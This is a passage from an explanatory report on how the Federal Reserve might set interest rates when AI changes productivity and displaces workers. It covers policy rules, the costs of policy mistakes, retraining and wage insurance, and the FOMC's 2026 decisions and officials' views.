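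One model produces the rise and fall that Cook described. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) simulates an improvement in AI that raises the real interest rate by about 0.08% at first. The extra return on AI equipment then shrinks as firms install more of it. But the simulation assumes that the improvement is temporary, and part of the decline results from that assumption.

How long AI raises r\* also depends on whether it keeps making firms more productive or does so only once. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) warns against judging this from early adopters, who may have had the most to gain. Suppose all firms are the same size, and the first fifth to use AI became 10% more productive while the rest will gain only 4%. The average gain is 5.2%, but a central bank that extrapolated from the early adopters would expect nearly twice as much. It would then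 overestimate potential output, see slack that wasn't there and keep interest rates too low.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the Fed cuts its rate to 2.5% because it believes the natural rate is 4.3%, but the natural rate has risen to 5.3%. Spending would increase, and by Kocherlakota's formula inflation could rise by up to half a percentage point. A household that spends $80,000 a year would then pay about $400 more for the same purchases after one year, and the extra cost would grow each year the policy continued. People whose pay adjusts slowly and retirees on fixed pensions would lose most. Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages would gain, because inflation would reduce the real value of their debt.

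A mistaken rate cut may do more harm later. Musalem points out that the Fed lost credibility on inflation in the 1970s, and that interest rates then stayed high long after inflation began to fall. Many of the people harmed by a mistaken cut may therefore be workers who lose their jobs when the Fed eventually has to correct it.

Now suppose the Fed keeps its rate at 4.5% because it believes the natural rate has risen, when the natural rate is still 4.3%. In a labor force of about 170 million, one point of avoidable unemployment means 1.7 million people out of work. Barr cited research showing that people who enter a weak labor market can earn less for years, which matters because young workers already show the clearest signs of harm from AI. With inflation at 3%, the mistake has one benefit, because the extra slack brings inflation back to 2% sooner, but it would have none if inflation were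 already at the target.

| | Cutting when the natural rate has risen | Holding when it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Rise, but few displaced workers fill them | Fall in most industries |
| Wages | Speed up, first where staff are scarce | Slow in most occupations |
| Inflation | Rises for many goods and services, including those that use little energy or computing equipment | Falls faster than the Fed forecast |
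| Who loses most | People on fixed or slow-moving incomes, and later those who lose jobs when rates rise | The unemployed, new graduates and borrowers |

Both mistakes can take a long time to show. If pay lags behind productivity, labor costs may stay low for a year or two after a mistaken rate cut, so inflation doesn't look like a problem until pay starts to catch up. A mistaken decision to hold rates is even harder to recognize, because long spells without work may raise the natural rate of unemployment from 4.3% toward 5.3%. Economists would then find a higher natural rate and might conclude that holding had been right.

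### Averaging and smaller steps

A policymaker who thinks a natural unemployment rate of 4.3% and one of 5.3% are equally likely can use the average, 4.8%, which gives an interest rate of 3.5%. That interest rate will be one percentage point off if either estimate is right, but choosing the wrong estimate would put it two points off. The natural rate may also lie between the two estimates, since Barr expects that structural change could affect some parts of the labor market and not others.

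Averaging makes sense only if both mistakes are about equally harmful. Paulson, discussing a surge in growth that might or might not come from productivity, said she would worry more about overheating if inflation had been above target for some time. In the example, a policymaker who gave three-quarters of the weight to the higher natural rate would set the rate at 4%. Paulson also said high unemployment would leave more room for patience. That advice is harder to apply to Cook's scenario, in which high unemployment might no longer mean the economy has spare workers.

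Uncertainty about what a rate cut will do is another reason for caution. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should usually take smaller steps. In its simplest form, his result is

best step = full step ÷ (1 + (uncertainty ÷ average effect)²)

Suppose a one-point rate cut lowers unemployment by 0.5 points on average, but the effect typically differs from that by 0.25 points. A policymaker who was certain the effect would be 0.5 points would cut by two points to lower unemployment by one point. The uncertainty is half the average effect, so Brainard's formula divides the two-point cut by 1.25 (one plus one-half squared), which gives 1.6 points. A larger cut would get closer to the goal on average, but its effect would also be less certain.

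This advice fits Cook's case well, because the effect of a rate cut depends on whether the unemployed can do the jobs that new spending creates. But in the example, even considerable uncertainty shrinks the cut by only a fifth, so Brainard's result is a weak reason not to cut at all.

In Money and Banking, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz recommend small, cautious steps while the evidence about AI is unclear, then quick and decisive moves once it is clear. They also want the Fed to announce this plan in advance so that a sudden change doesn't shock markets. Because interest rates are now well above zero, they dismiss the usual objection to small steps, which is that a central bank with little room to cut should act fast. A better objection is that lasting slack may turn into structural unemployment. Waiting for clear evidence does little harm if unemployment is at 4.0%, but much more if it has already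 risen to 5.3% and people are losing touch with the labor market.

### Rules that respond to changes

Orphanides and Williams proposed a more radical remedy, which is to respond to changes in the economy instead of comparing its current level with an uncertain benchmark. According to Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, they found that underestimating how badly economists measure such benchmarks costs much more than overestimating it. The first-difference rule applies their idea. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) gave it as

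new rate = previous quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + the past year's change in (u\* − unemployment rate)

The first-difference rule doesn't use r\*, and a steady error in u\* cancels out. Suppose the Fed believes the natural rate of unemployment is 4.2% when it has been 5% for years. The balanced-approach rule would set the interest rate 1.6 percentage points too low. The first-difference rule subtracts last year's unemployment gap from this year's, and the 0.8-point error cancels because it is the same in both.

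The cancellation fails if the natural rate is moving. Suppose the Fed's policy rate starts at 4%, inflation is 3%, and unemployment has risen from 4.3% to 5.3% over the past year. The 4% starting point is realistic, since Fed chair Kevin Warsh announced in October that the FOMC was keeping its rate at 3.75% to 4% (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

| Change in u\* over the year | Calculation | New rate |
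|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 0.5 − 1 | 3.5% |
| Up one point | 4 + 0.5 − 1 + 1 | 4.5% |

To choose between 3.5% and 4.5%, the Fed needs to know how much of the rise in unemployment is structural. Cook raised this question, and the Fed can't answer it with the rule.

The Federal Reserve simplified the formula in its 2026 report. The current version leaves out u\* and subtracts the whole increase in unemployment over the past year:

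new rate = previous quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − the past year's change in the unemployment rate

The simpler formula gives 3.5% in the example whether or not the natural rate has risen, because it effectively treats every increase in unemployment as an increase in slack. It needs no estimates, but in Cook's scenario it would lead the Fed to cut rates when it should not.

That error would correct itself slowly. Suppose unemployment rises by a quarter of a point each quarter for a year, entirely for structural reasons, and then stays at 5.3%, while inflation remains at 3%. After reaching 3.5%, the rule's rate falls to 3.25% and then starts rising, because unemployment has stopped increasing and inflation is still too high. A year after reaching 3.5%, the rate is back at 4%. It would return to 4% sooner if the cuts had pushed inflation up.

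The natural rate would rarely rise by a full point in a year. If Ahn and Carollo are right that it rose by about 0.2 points over more than three years, ignoring the change would throw the current formula off by less than a tenth of a point in any one year. The flaw becomes serious only if AI displaces people much faster than it has so far.

Another drawback of first-difference rules is that they often make employment and inflation more volatile than rules based on levels do, according to the Fed's 2026 report. Versions that use output instead of unemployment also depend on an estimate of potential output growth, which is harder to judge during a productivity boom. Because these rules and the balanced-approach rule go wrong for different reasons, a large difference between their results can be a sign that the decision depends heavily on estimates of u\* or r\*.

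### The argument for cutting in a productivity boom

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion from an AI boom. Before he became Fed chair in May 2026, Warsh predicted that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", Axios reported. He argued for lower interest rates on the grounds that higher productivity holds down costs, the same reasoning Greenspan had used in 1996 to leave rates alone.

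The effect of slow wage growth on the natural rate of unemployment strengthens this argument. In December 2025 Warsh said that "productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains", according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Suppose inflation starts at 3%, unemployment and its natural rate are both 4.3%, and r\* is 1%, so the balanced-approach rule prescribes an interest rate of 4.5%. If AI lowers inflation by half a point, the prescribed interest rate falls by 0.75 points. If pay is also slow to catch up with productivity and the natural rate of unemployment falls by 0.3 points, the prescribed interest rate falls by another 0.6 points, to 3.15%.

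This calculation assumes the neutral rate, r\*, stays the same. If r\* rose by half a point, the result would be about 3.65%. If r\* rose before inflation or the natural rate had fallen, the rule would give 5%, and the Fed would need to raise its rate before it could cut.

Data center construction and rising share prices can increase spending before AI raises productivity. Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee argued that the Fed should counteract such spending with higher rates, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). He saw room for lower rates only if the productivity gains came as a surprise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Goolsbee Warns Against Front-Running Productivity Growth* (2026). This view matches the Chicago Fed's simulations.

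The case for low rates also depends on how long the productivity gains last. If productivity rises only briefly, Musalem explains, costs fall but people don't expect to be much richer, so inflation and interest rates can both come down. If it keeps growing quickly, households and firms have more reason to borrow against future income, and their spending may raise inflation by more than lower costs reduce it. Warsh has called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", but the longer the gains last, the weaker the case for low rates becomes, unless AI also moves enough income to people who save it.

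In February 2026, the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 economists for Clark Center Forum's *FTxBooth* (2026). Almost 60% expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 points each over two years, according to the Financial Times report quoted in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. Under the balanced-approach rule, a 0.2-point fall in both would justify only half a point of cuts. The economists answered before most of the year's advances in AI, but faster progress wouldn't necessarily lower prices before it raised investment.

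Supporters of lower rates can also argue that cheap borrowing would encourage firms to invest in AI and bring the productivity gains forward. Musalem accepts that financing costs affect such investment, but he doubts the Fed could rely on this effect. If people stopped believing inflation would return to 2%, lenders would demand higher long-term interest rates, and investment could fall. He would restrain demand now and cut rates later if the gains appeared. If they did, waiting would have meant losing some investment and employment.

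*AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) gives a reason for higher rates that doesn't depend on inflation. Low rates during an investment boom can encourage companies to borrow too much, and the resulting bust can destroy jobs quickly. Higher rates would spread the same investment over more years. A bust is a real danger, but the Fed would have to judge how much AI investment is too much, which may be even harder than estimating the natural rate.

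The evidence so far supports the objection better than the argument for cutting. AI investment has clearly added to demand, and inflation rose in the first half of 2026. Klein reported that by the summer Warsh himself was describing a "race" between efficiency gains and business spending that was driving up prices. If the efficiency gains outweigh the effect of that spending on prices, the case for lower rates will become much stronger.

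Cook and Warsh could then both be right. Suppose r\* is 1% and unemployment and its natural rate are both 5.3%, so there is no slack, but AI has lowered inflation from 3% to 2%. The interest rate given by the balanced-approach rule would fall from 4.5% to 3%. The Fed could cut because inflation had fallen, even though the cut wouldn't help the displaced programmers find suitable jobs.

### Training and wage insurance

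Other policies could reduce structural unemployment directly. Suppose retraining allowed 850,000 unemployed people to take jobs that employers had been unable to fill. Unemployment and the natural rate would both fall by about half a point, from 5.3% to 4.8%. The balanced-approach rule would still give an interest rate of 4.5%, so unemployment would be lower without a rate cut or the inflation that might follow one.

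Barr agrees that a structural rise in unemployment would need policies outside the Fed's control, but he calls the record of past efforts to help displaced workers "not encouraging". He cites the economist Lawrence Katz, whose work includes some of the best evidence that training can succeed. In 2022 Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in specific industries, such as health care, information technology and manufacturing. The programs choose occupations in which employers are hiring, teach skills that lead to a recognized certificate, and help people find work afterward. The trials assigned places to eligible applicants at random, so the programs probably caused the differences in later earnings. Participants out-earned the comparison groups by between a little over 10% and more than 30%, and in several programs the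 gains lasted for years.

These results may not carry over fully to people displaced by AI. The programs screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, so a program open to everyone might do less well. Much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid jobs, which raises earnings more than it lowers unemployment. A laid-off programmer who earned $120,000 also starts from a very different position than a low-wage worker. Some of the most successful training was for computer support jobs, and AI may now reduce demand for those.

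The evidence for general job training is weaker. In 2017, Kenneth Fortson and colleagues reported on a large randomized study of federal employment programs for displaced workers and low-income adults. Help from employment counselors raised earnings, but adding access to training funds did not measurably raise them further over two and a half years. Training may still raise earnings later, since people earn less while they are in class. But the contrast with the industry programs suggests that paying for courses isn't enough.

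Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if they accept a new job at lower pay, so they have less reason to keep searching for one that matches their old salary. A US program for people who had lost jobs to foreign trade offered those aged 50 or older half the difference, generally up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose salary fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received $8,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second.

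In 2024, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit of 50. Those who could get wage insurance returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The researchers calculated that the program could pay for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. This wasn't a randomized trial, but the two groups should be similar in most other ways.

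A randomized trial in Canada in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job quickly, but only slightly increased the share who did. The two studies' different results make it hard to predict how much wage insurance would help people displaced by AI. The US program also generally excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so many former programmers wouldn't have qualified. And wage insurance can only shorten the search for jobs people can already do.

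## How the Fed read the labor market in 2026

Unemployment fell from 4.3% in January to 4.0% in November, so the FOMC never had to decide whether a rise in unemployment reflected slack. Instead, it had to weigh weak hiring against inflation. In January two voting members wanted to cut interest rates, but by September all twelve supported an increase.

| Meeting | Unemployment rate that month | Decision | Voting members who favored a cut | Voting members who favored an increase |
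|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27–28 | 4.3% | Hold at 3.5% to 3.75% | 2 | 0 |
| April 28–29 | 4.3% | Hold at 3.5% to 3.75% | 1 | 0 |
| July 28–29 | 4.1% | Hold at 3.5% to 3.75% | 0 | 3 |
| September 15–16 | 4.2% | Raise to 3.75% to 4% | 0 | 12 |
| October 27–28 | 4.1% | Hold at 3.75% to 4% | 0 | 2 |

The labor market changed too little to explain this shift, but inflation had risen. PCE prices rose 2.9% over 2025 and 4.1% in the year to May. Inflation eased to 3.4% by August, still well above the Fed's 2% target.

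### Worries about hiring

The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for January report that those who wanted a rate cut were more worried about the labor market than about persistent inflation. Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran were the two voting members who wanted a cut. The minutes, which the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting, summarize the discussion without naming speakers and use words such as "several" and "most" instead of numbers.

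At the Fed's January meeting, several participants said businesses were hiring cautiously because they were unsure about the economy and about what AI would do to the labor market. In April, several participants had heard that firms might delay or reduce hiring "in anticipation of adopting AI technologies", according to the Federal Reserve's minutes of that meeting.

Delayed hiring is hard to classify as slack or structural unemployment. Suppose an insurance company leaves ten jobs unfilled while it finds out whether AI can do the work. If it can't, the company will fill the jobs, and higher demand for insurance might make it do so sooner. If it can, the jobs will disappear. Until the trial is over, even the company doesn't know whether a rate cut could lead it to hire.

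Participants also disagreed about whether slow job growth was a problem. In April, several thought it might match the slow growth of the labor force, while a few saw it as a possible sign of fragility. Several warned that if demand for workers fell, unemployment could rise sharply.

The Fed's staff had been more optimistic in January, when they forecast that unemployment would fall below their estimate of the natural rate by the end of the year. By April, though, they expected it to stay close to its long-run level through 2027. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, slightly below the usual natural-rate estimates of 4.1% to 4.3%, so the January forecast looks accurate so far.

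### Cook's position in May

Cook (2026) returned to the subject at Stanford on May 27, in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*. She said that unemployment of 4.3% was in line with estimates of the natural rate, which suggested that labor supply and demand were roughly balanced. She still thought AI might destroy jobs before it created new ones, but said there was no conclusive evidence that this was happening.

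Cook mentioned a 2025 Fed survey in which the vast majority of small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs. The survey is weak evidence about displacement overall because the clearest signs of harm to young workers come from payroll records that mostly cover larger employers. A firm can also stop hiring graduates without noticing much change in its total labor costs.

Cook wanted to hold rates steady. She expected inflation to start falling again without a rate increase and the labor market to remain stable without a cut. She was prepared to raise rates if inflation didn't fall soon enough, and to lower them "should the labor market deteriorate".

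That last commitment seems to conflict with her February argument that rate cuts might not help people who lose their jobs to AI. But AI was only one of the risks she described in May. She also thought the conflict in the Middle East could weaken demand, and a rate cut is the usual response to weak demand. She didn't say how she would respond in the hardest case for a policymaker, when unemployment rises and the cause is unclear.

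### Full employment and the September increase

By July, officials were more confident about the labor market. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that month report that several participants thought "fears about AI leading to widespread layoffs had not materialized to date". A few thought AI had so far produced a "limited net effect on employment", because some workers had lost jobs while data center construction had created others.

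Workers and vacancies can be mismatched even when the net effect is small. Several participants reported strong demand and notable pay increases for electricians, machinists and engineers. One would expect such increases when particular skills are scarce, but Cook's scenario also includes rising unemployment, and unemployment was not rising.

At the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole conference on August 28, Fed chair Kevin Warsh called the labor market "consistent with full employment", with the jobless rate at 4.1% (Warsh 2026, *In Our Time*). He acknowledged that recent graduates were a concern and that people might worry about future disruption. But he said most people who wanted work had jobs or were finding them, and that monthly job gains would naturally be small when the labor force was barely growing.

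He attributed low turnover partly to the many people who changed jobs after the pandemic. If many workers and employers found better matches then, they would have less reason to part now, and low hiring would not necessarily mean weak demand. This fits the low layoffs and modest quit rate, but it doesn't explain why college graduates who were already unemployed had more trouble finding work.

PCE inflation was 3.7%, and Warsh said the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices". To leave rates alone, he said, officials had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving toward 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed". On September 16 the FOMC decided that inflation had not met this standard and raised its rate by a quarter of a point. Rogers (2026) reported in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision* that it was the first increase in three years.

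Warsh described the increase as removing "a dose of accommodation", meaning that low interest rates had still been stimulating the economy. Before the increase, the middle of the Fed's target range was about 3.6% and core PCE inflation was about 3.2%, so the inflation-adjusted rate was about 0.4%. That is below the 1% neutral rate used in the earlier examples, which supports his description. The increase raised the inflation-adjusted rate to about 0.7%, still below 1%. If the neutral rate is 0.5%, though, the increase moved policy from slightly stimulating the economy to slightly restraining it.

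The balanced-approach rule also shows why unemployment played little part in the decision. With a neutral rate of 1%, a natural unemployment rate of 4.2% and actual unemployment of 4.1%, the rule gives 1 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 5.0%. Unemployment contributes only the last 0.2 points. If the natural unemployment rate were 4.1%, the rule would give 4.8%, still well above the Fed's rate. Warsh rejects mechanical use of such formulas, but this one points in the same direction as his decision.

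### AI as a source of inflation

By then, officials' most pressing question about AI had become how much its construction boom was adding to inflation. In May, Cook had said that companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion in data center plans but completed only a small part of them. Electricity and water prices had each risen about 5% in a year. Still, she named gasoline as the main cause of the recent rise in inflation, and the Fed's staff also blamed tariffs.

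According to Newsquawk's (2026) summary of the June minutes, most participants discussed scenarios in which the labor market stayed stable but AI-related demand, the Middle East conflict or tariffs kept inflation high. In July, officials disagreed about how far AI's effects on prices had spread. Several thought the effects on consumer prices were still limited to certain products. Several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more widely, or soon would, by adding to total spending. A few thought it was too early to know.

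This disagreement matters because raising interest rates is an appropriate response to only some price increases. Suppose computers, phones and software make up 3% of household spending, and a chip shortage raises their prices by 10% in a year. That adds 0.3 percentage points to inflation. If their prices then stop rising, the effect disappears the next year without any action by the Fed. But if data centers also compete with homebuilders for electricians and with factories for power, costs rise for many other firms. Higher rates can reduce that competition by discouraging some of the spending.

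Cook made the same distinction in a speech on September 28, according to *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026). She said that using monetary policy against inflation in a single sector "could be a mistake" because the Fed's tools are too blunt. Her February argument about unemployment relied on similar reasoning.

She was more concerned that price pressures were spreading. She expected AI to make the economy productive enough to lower inflation modestly "within the next few years", but not soon enough to offset price pressures later in 2026. She also said there was limited evidence that AI was widely disrupting the labor market. Three days later, she called AI's effect on inflation one of her main concerns for 2027, according to Saphir.

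Warsh had offered some evidence that inflation was broad. Over the previous year, prices had risen by more than 3% for 54% of the goods and services in the PCE index, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. This doesn't show that AI caused the inflation, since energy costs and tariffs can also affect many prices.

Cook was also reconsidering how the Fed should treat supply shocks, such as a jump in oil prices. Central banks have usually not raised rates in response, because higher rates can't produce more oil but can put people out of work. Cook told New York Fed president John Williams on October 1 that such shocks had become more frequent and their effects surprisingly persistent, so the best response might now be different. If the Fed became quicker to raise rates after supply shocks, it would be more likely to raise them when an investment boom caused shortages, even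 if AI was also displacing workers.

### The October pause and the December decision

In September, most Fed officials expected another rate increase before the end of the year (Barrett, 2026, *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end*). Twelve projected one more quarter-point increase and four projected two, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*.

The Fed didn't raise rates in October, but the minutes describe the decision as "a close call", according to *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026). The vote was 10 to 2, with both dissenters preferring an increase, according to a Chinese news report, *美联储10月会议纪要* (东方财富网, 2026). Most of those who supported the pause wanted more data, including evidence on whether demand from AI investment would last. Several participants thought policy was still not restrictive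 enough.

AI investment affects jobs as well as prices. In July several participants discussed the risk that AI would disappoint investors, share prices would fall and consumers would spend less. If unemployment rose as a result, the increase would mostly be slack, even though AI was involved, and a rate cut could help reverse it. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) reported that officials were also concerned in October about the rapid growth of debt and opaque financing behind the boom.

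As of December 5, the evidence pointed to a rate increase at the Fed's next decision on December 9. Nearly all participants at the October meeting expected further increases to be appropriate if the economy developed as they forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Minutes Show Nearly All Participants Expected More Rate Hikes* (2026). A couple were open to raising rates by more than a quarter of a point in December if inflation data were bad. Global News reported that economists still expected an increase after November's jobs report.

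### What officials might do if unemployment rose

Fed officials have discussed many parts of Cook's scenario, so the table compares how they might respond if unemployment rose while productivity growth stayed strong. It draws on the speeches covered earlier and two other sources. Yardeni Research (2026), an investment research firm, summarized officials' statements on AI, including Barr's and Waller's. San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly gave her view in November in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (Daly, 2026). The last column is inferred from these statements and does not represent commitments by the officials.

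| Official | Stated view | What it suggests for interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | Rate cuts may not reduce AI-caused unemployment without adding to inflation | Cut if demand is weak, but be cautious if displacement is the cause |
| Barr | Structural unemployment needs policies outside the Fed's control, and an AI boom is unlikely to be a reason to cut | Don't use rate cuts to treat the structural part |
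| Musalem | The Fed shouldn't count on future productivity gains to lower inflation | Wait for the gains before cutting |
| Goolsbee | Spending that arrives before productivity gains calls for higher rates | Cut only if the gains exceed what people expected |
| Jefferson | Faster productivity growth raises the neutral rate | Set a higher rate for any given amount of slack |
| Paulson | Overheating is a greater worry after a long period of high inflation, but high unemployment leaves more room for patience | Give weight to how far both goals are from being met |
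| Williams | Recognizing a change in trend productivity growth takes years | Expect early estimates of slack to be wrong |
| Daly | Policymakers must examine what AI is doing now, as well as its promise | Wait for evidence in the data on growth, productivity, inflation and jobs |
| Waller | AI and workers complement each other, and living standards will rise | Treat weak hiring as a possible reason to cut |
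| Warsh | AI should lower inflation, and the Fed's two goals don't conflict over the medium term | Cut if underlying inflation is falling |

Waller's entry is among the least certain. In October 2025 he said that the United States had seven times as much capital, such as machines and buildings, as in 1950, but about the same unemployment. This is good evidence that machines don't permanently put people out of work, but Cook is concerned about the transition. In January, Waller voted to cut rates because of the risks to employment. By July he had joined the majority in voting to hold, which suggests he is willing to change his position as inflation and the labor market change.

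Warsh and Cook differ more directly. In Cook's scenario, the Fed can reduce unemployment only by accepting more inflation. Warsh said in August that he did not believe the dual mandate "works at cross-purposes", because high inflation itself damages prosperity. He was talking about the medium term, so his view could be consistent with a conflict that lasts a year or two. But a policymaker who expects the two goals to be compatible may be slower to recognize when they conflict.

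Warsh has also declined to say how he would respond to particular data. He thinks economists don't understand the economy well enough to rely on a simple formula, and that officials who commit in advance find it harder to change course. Declining to commit leaves him free to react to a new kind of unemployment, but it gives the public little idea of what he would do.

Axios quoted Musalem's warning that it "would be risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" to solve the current inflation problem. Daly was also cautious, though she said the United States had a "technology-driven growth boom". She compared ten-year averages of productivity growth over more than a century. Electrification had produced a large, lasting increase and the internet a smaller one, but AI's effect did not yet look as large as electrification's. However, a ten-year average changes slowly, so it would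 still look modest early in a real boom.

If unemployment actually rose, much more would be at stake than in 2026. Officials who agreed in September could then differ by a full percentage point on the natural rate, and therefore by two points on the interest rate under the balanced-approach rule.

### The task force on productivity and jobs

The Fed has asked a group of outsiders to study some of these questions. In June it announced five task forces on monetary policy, including one on productivity and jobs. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) describes that group's job as assessing the economic effects of new general-purpose technologies, including AI, to inform the Fed's decisions. Fed staff support the task forces, which operate independently and report their findings to the FOMC.

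Irwin named three members: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic. They know the technology and the economics of growth well, but all three have ties to companies that invest in AI or sell it. Such companies can benefit from optimistic productivity forecasts, and may have reason to exaggerate how much work AI can replace because that makes their products sound more valuable. The FOMC would therefore need to compare the group's conclusions with independent data on hiring and output.

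On November 16 the task force held a public conference in San Francisco to gather a wider range of views, though no labor union had a speaker on the agenda. Warsh and the heads of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the payment companies Stripe and Affirm discussed how quickly businesses were adopting AI, with Warsh leading the discussion. A panel on AI's effects on the economy included the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and Cecilia Rouse, president of the Brookings Institution. Daly then asked employers and the chief economist of the job site Indeed about their experience. The final discussion featured Andreessen and Gina Raimondo, who runs RAISE US, the group that helped produce the estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs.

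In August, Warsh had listed questions that the group would help the Fed consider, including whether firms' use of AI would be "complementary or competitive to labor". The answer could help economists forecast the natural rate of unemployment. If companies that buy more AI also hire more people to work with it, there is less reason to expect the natural rate to rise. If they hire fewer, the Fed would still need to know whether the people they would otherwise have hired could find other jobs. Warsh also asked whether AI would cause a significant, sustained rise in productivity, and when.

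The task force was due to deliver its recommendations by the end of 2026. Warsh said they would have "no bearing" on the Fed's current decisions, so they would probably not influence interest rates until 2027 or later.
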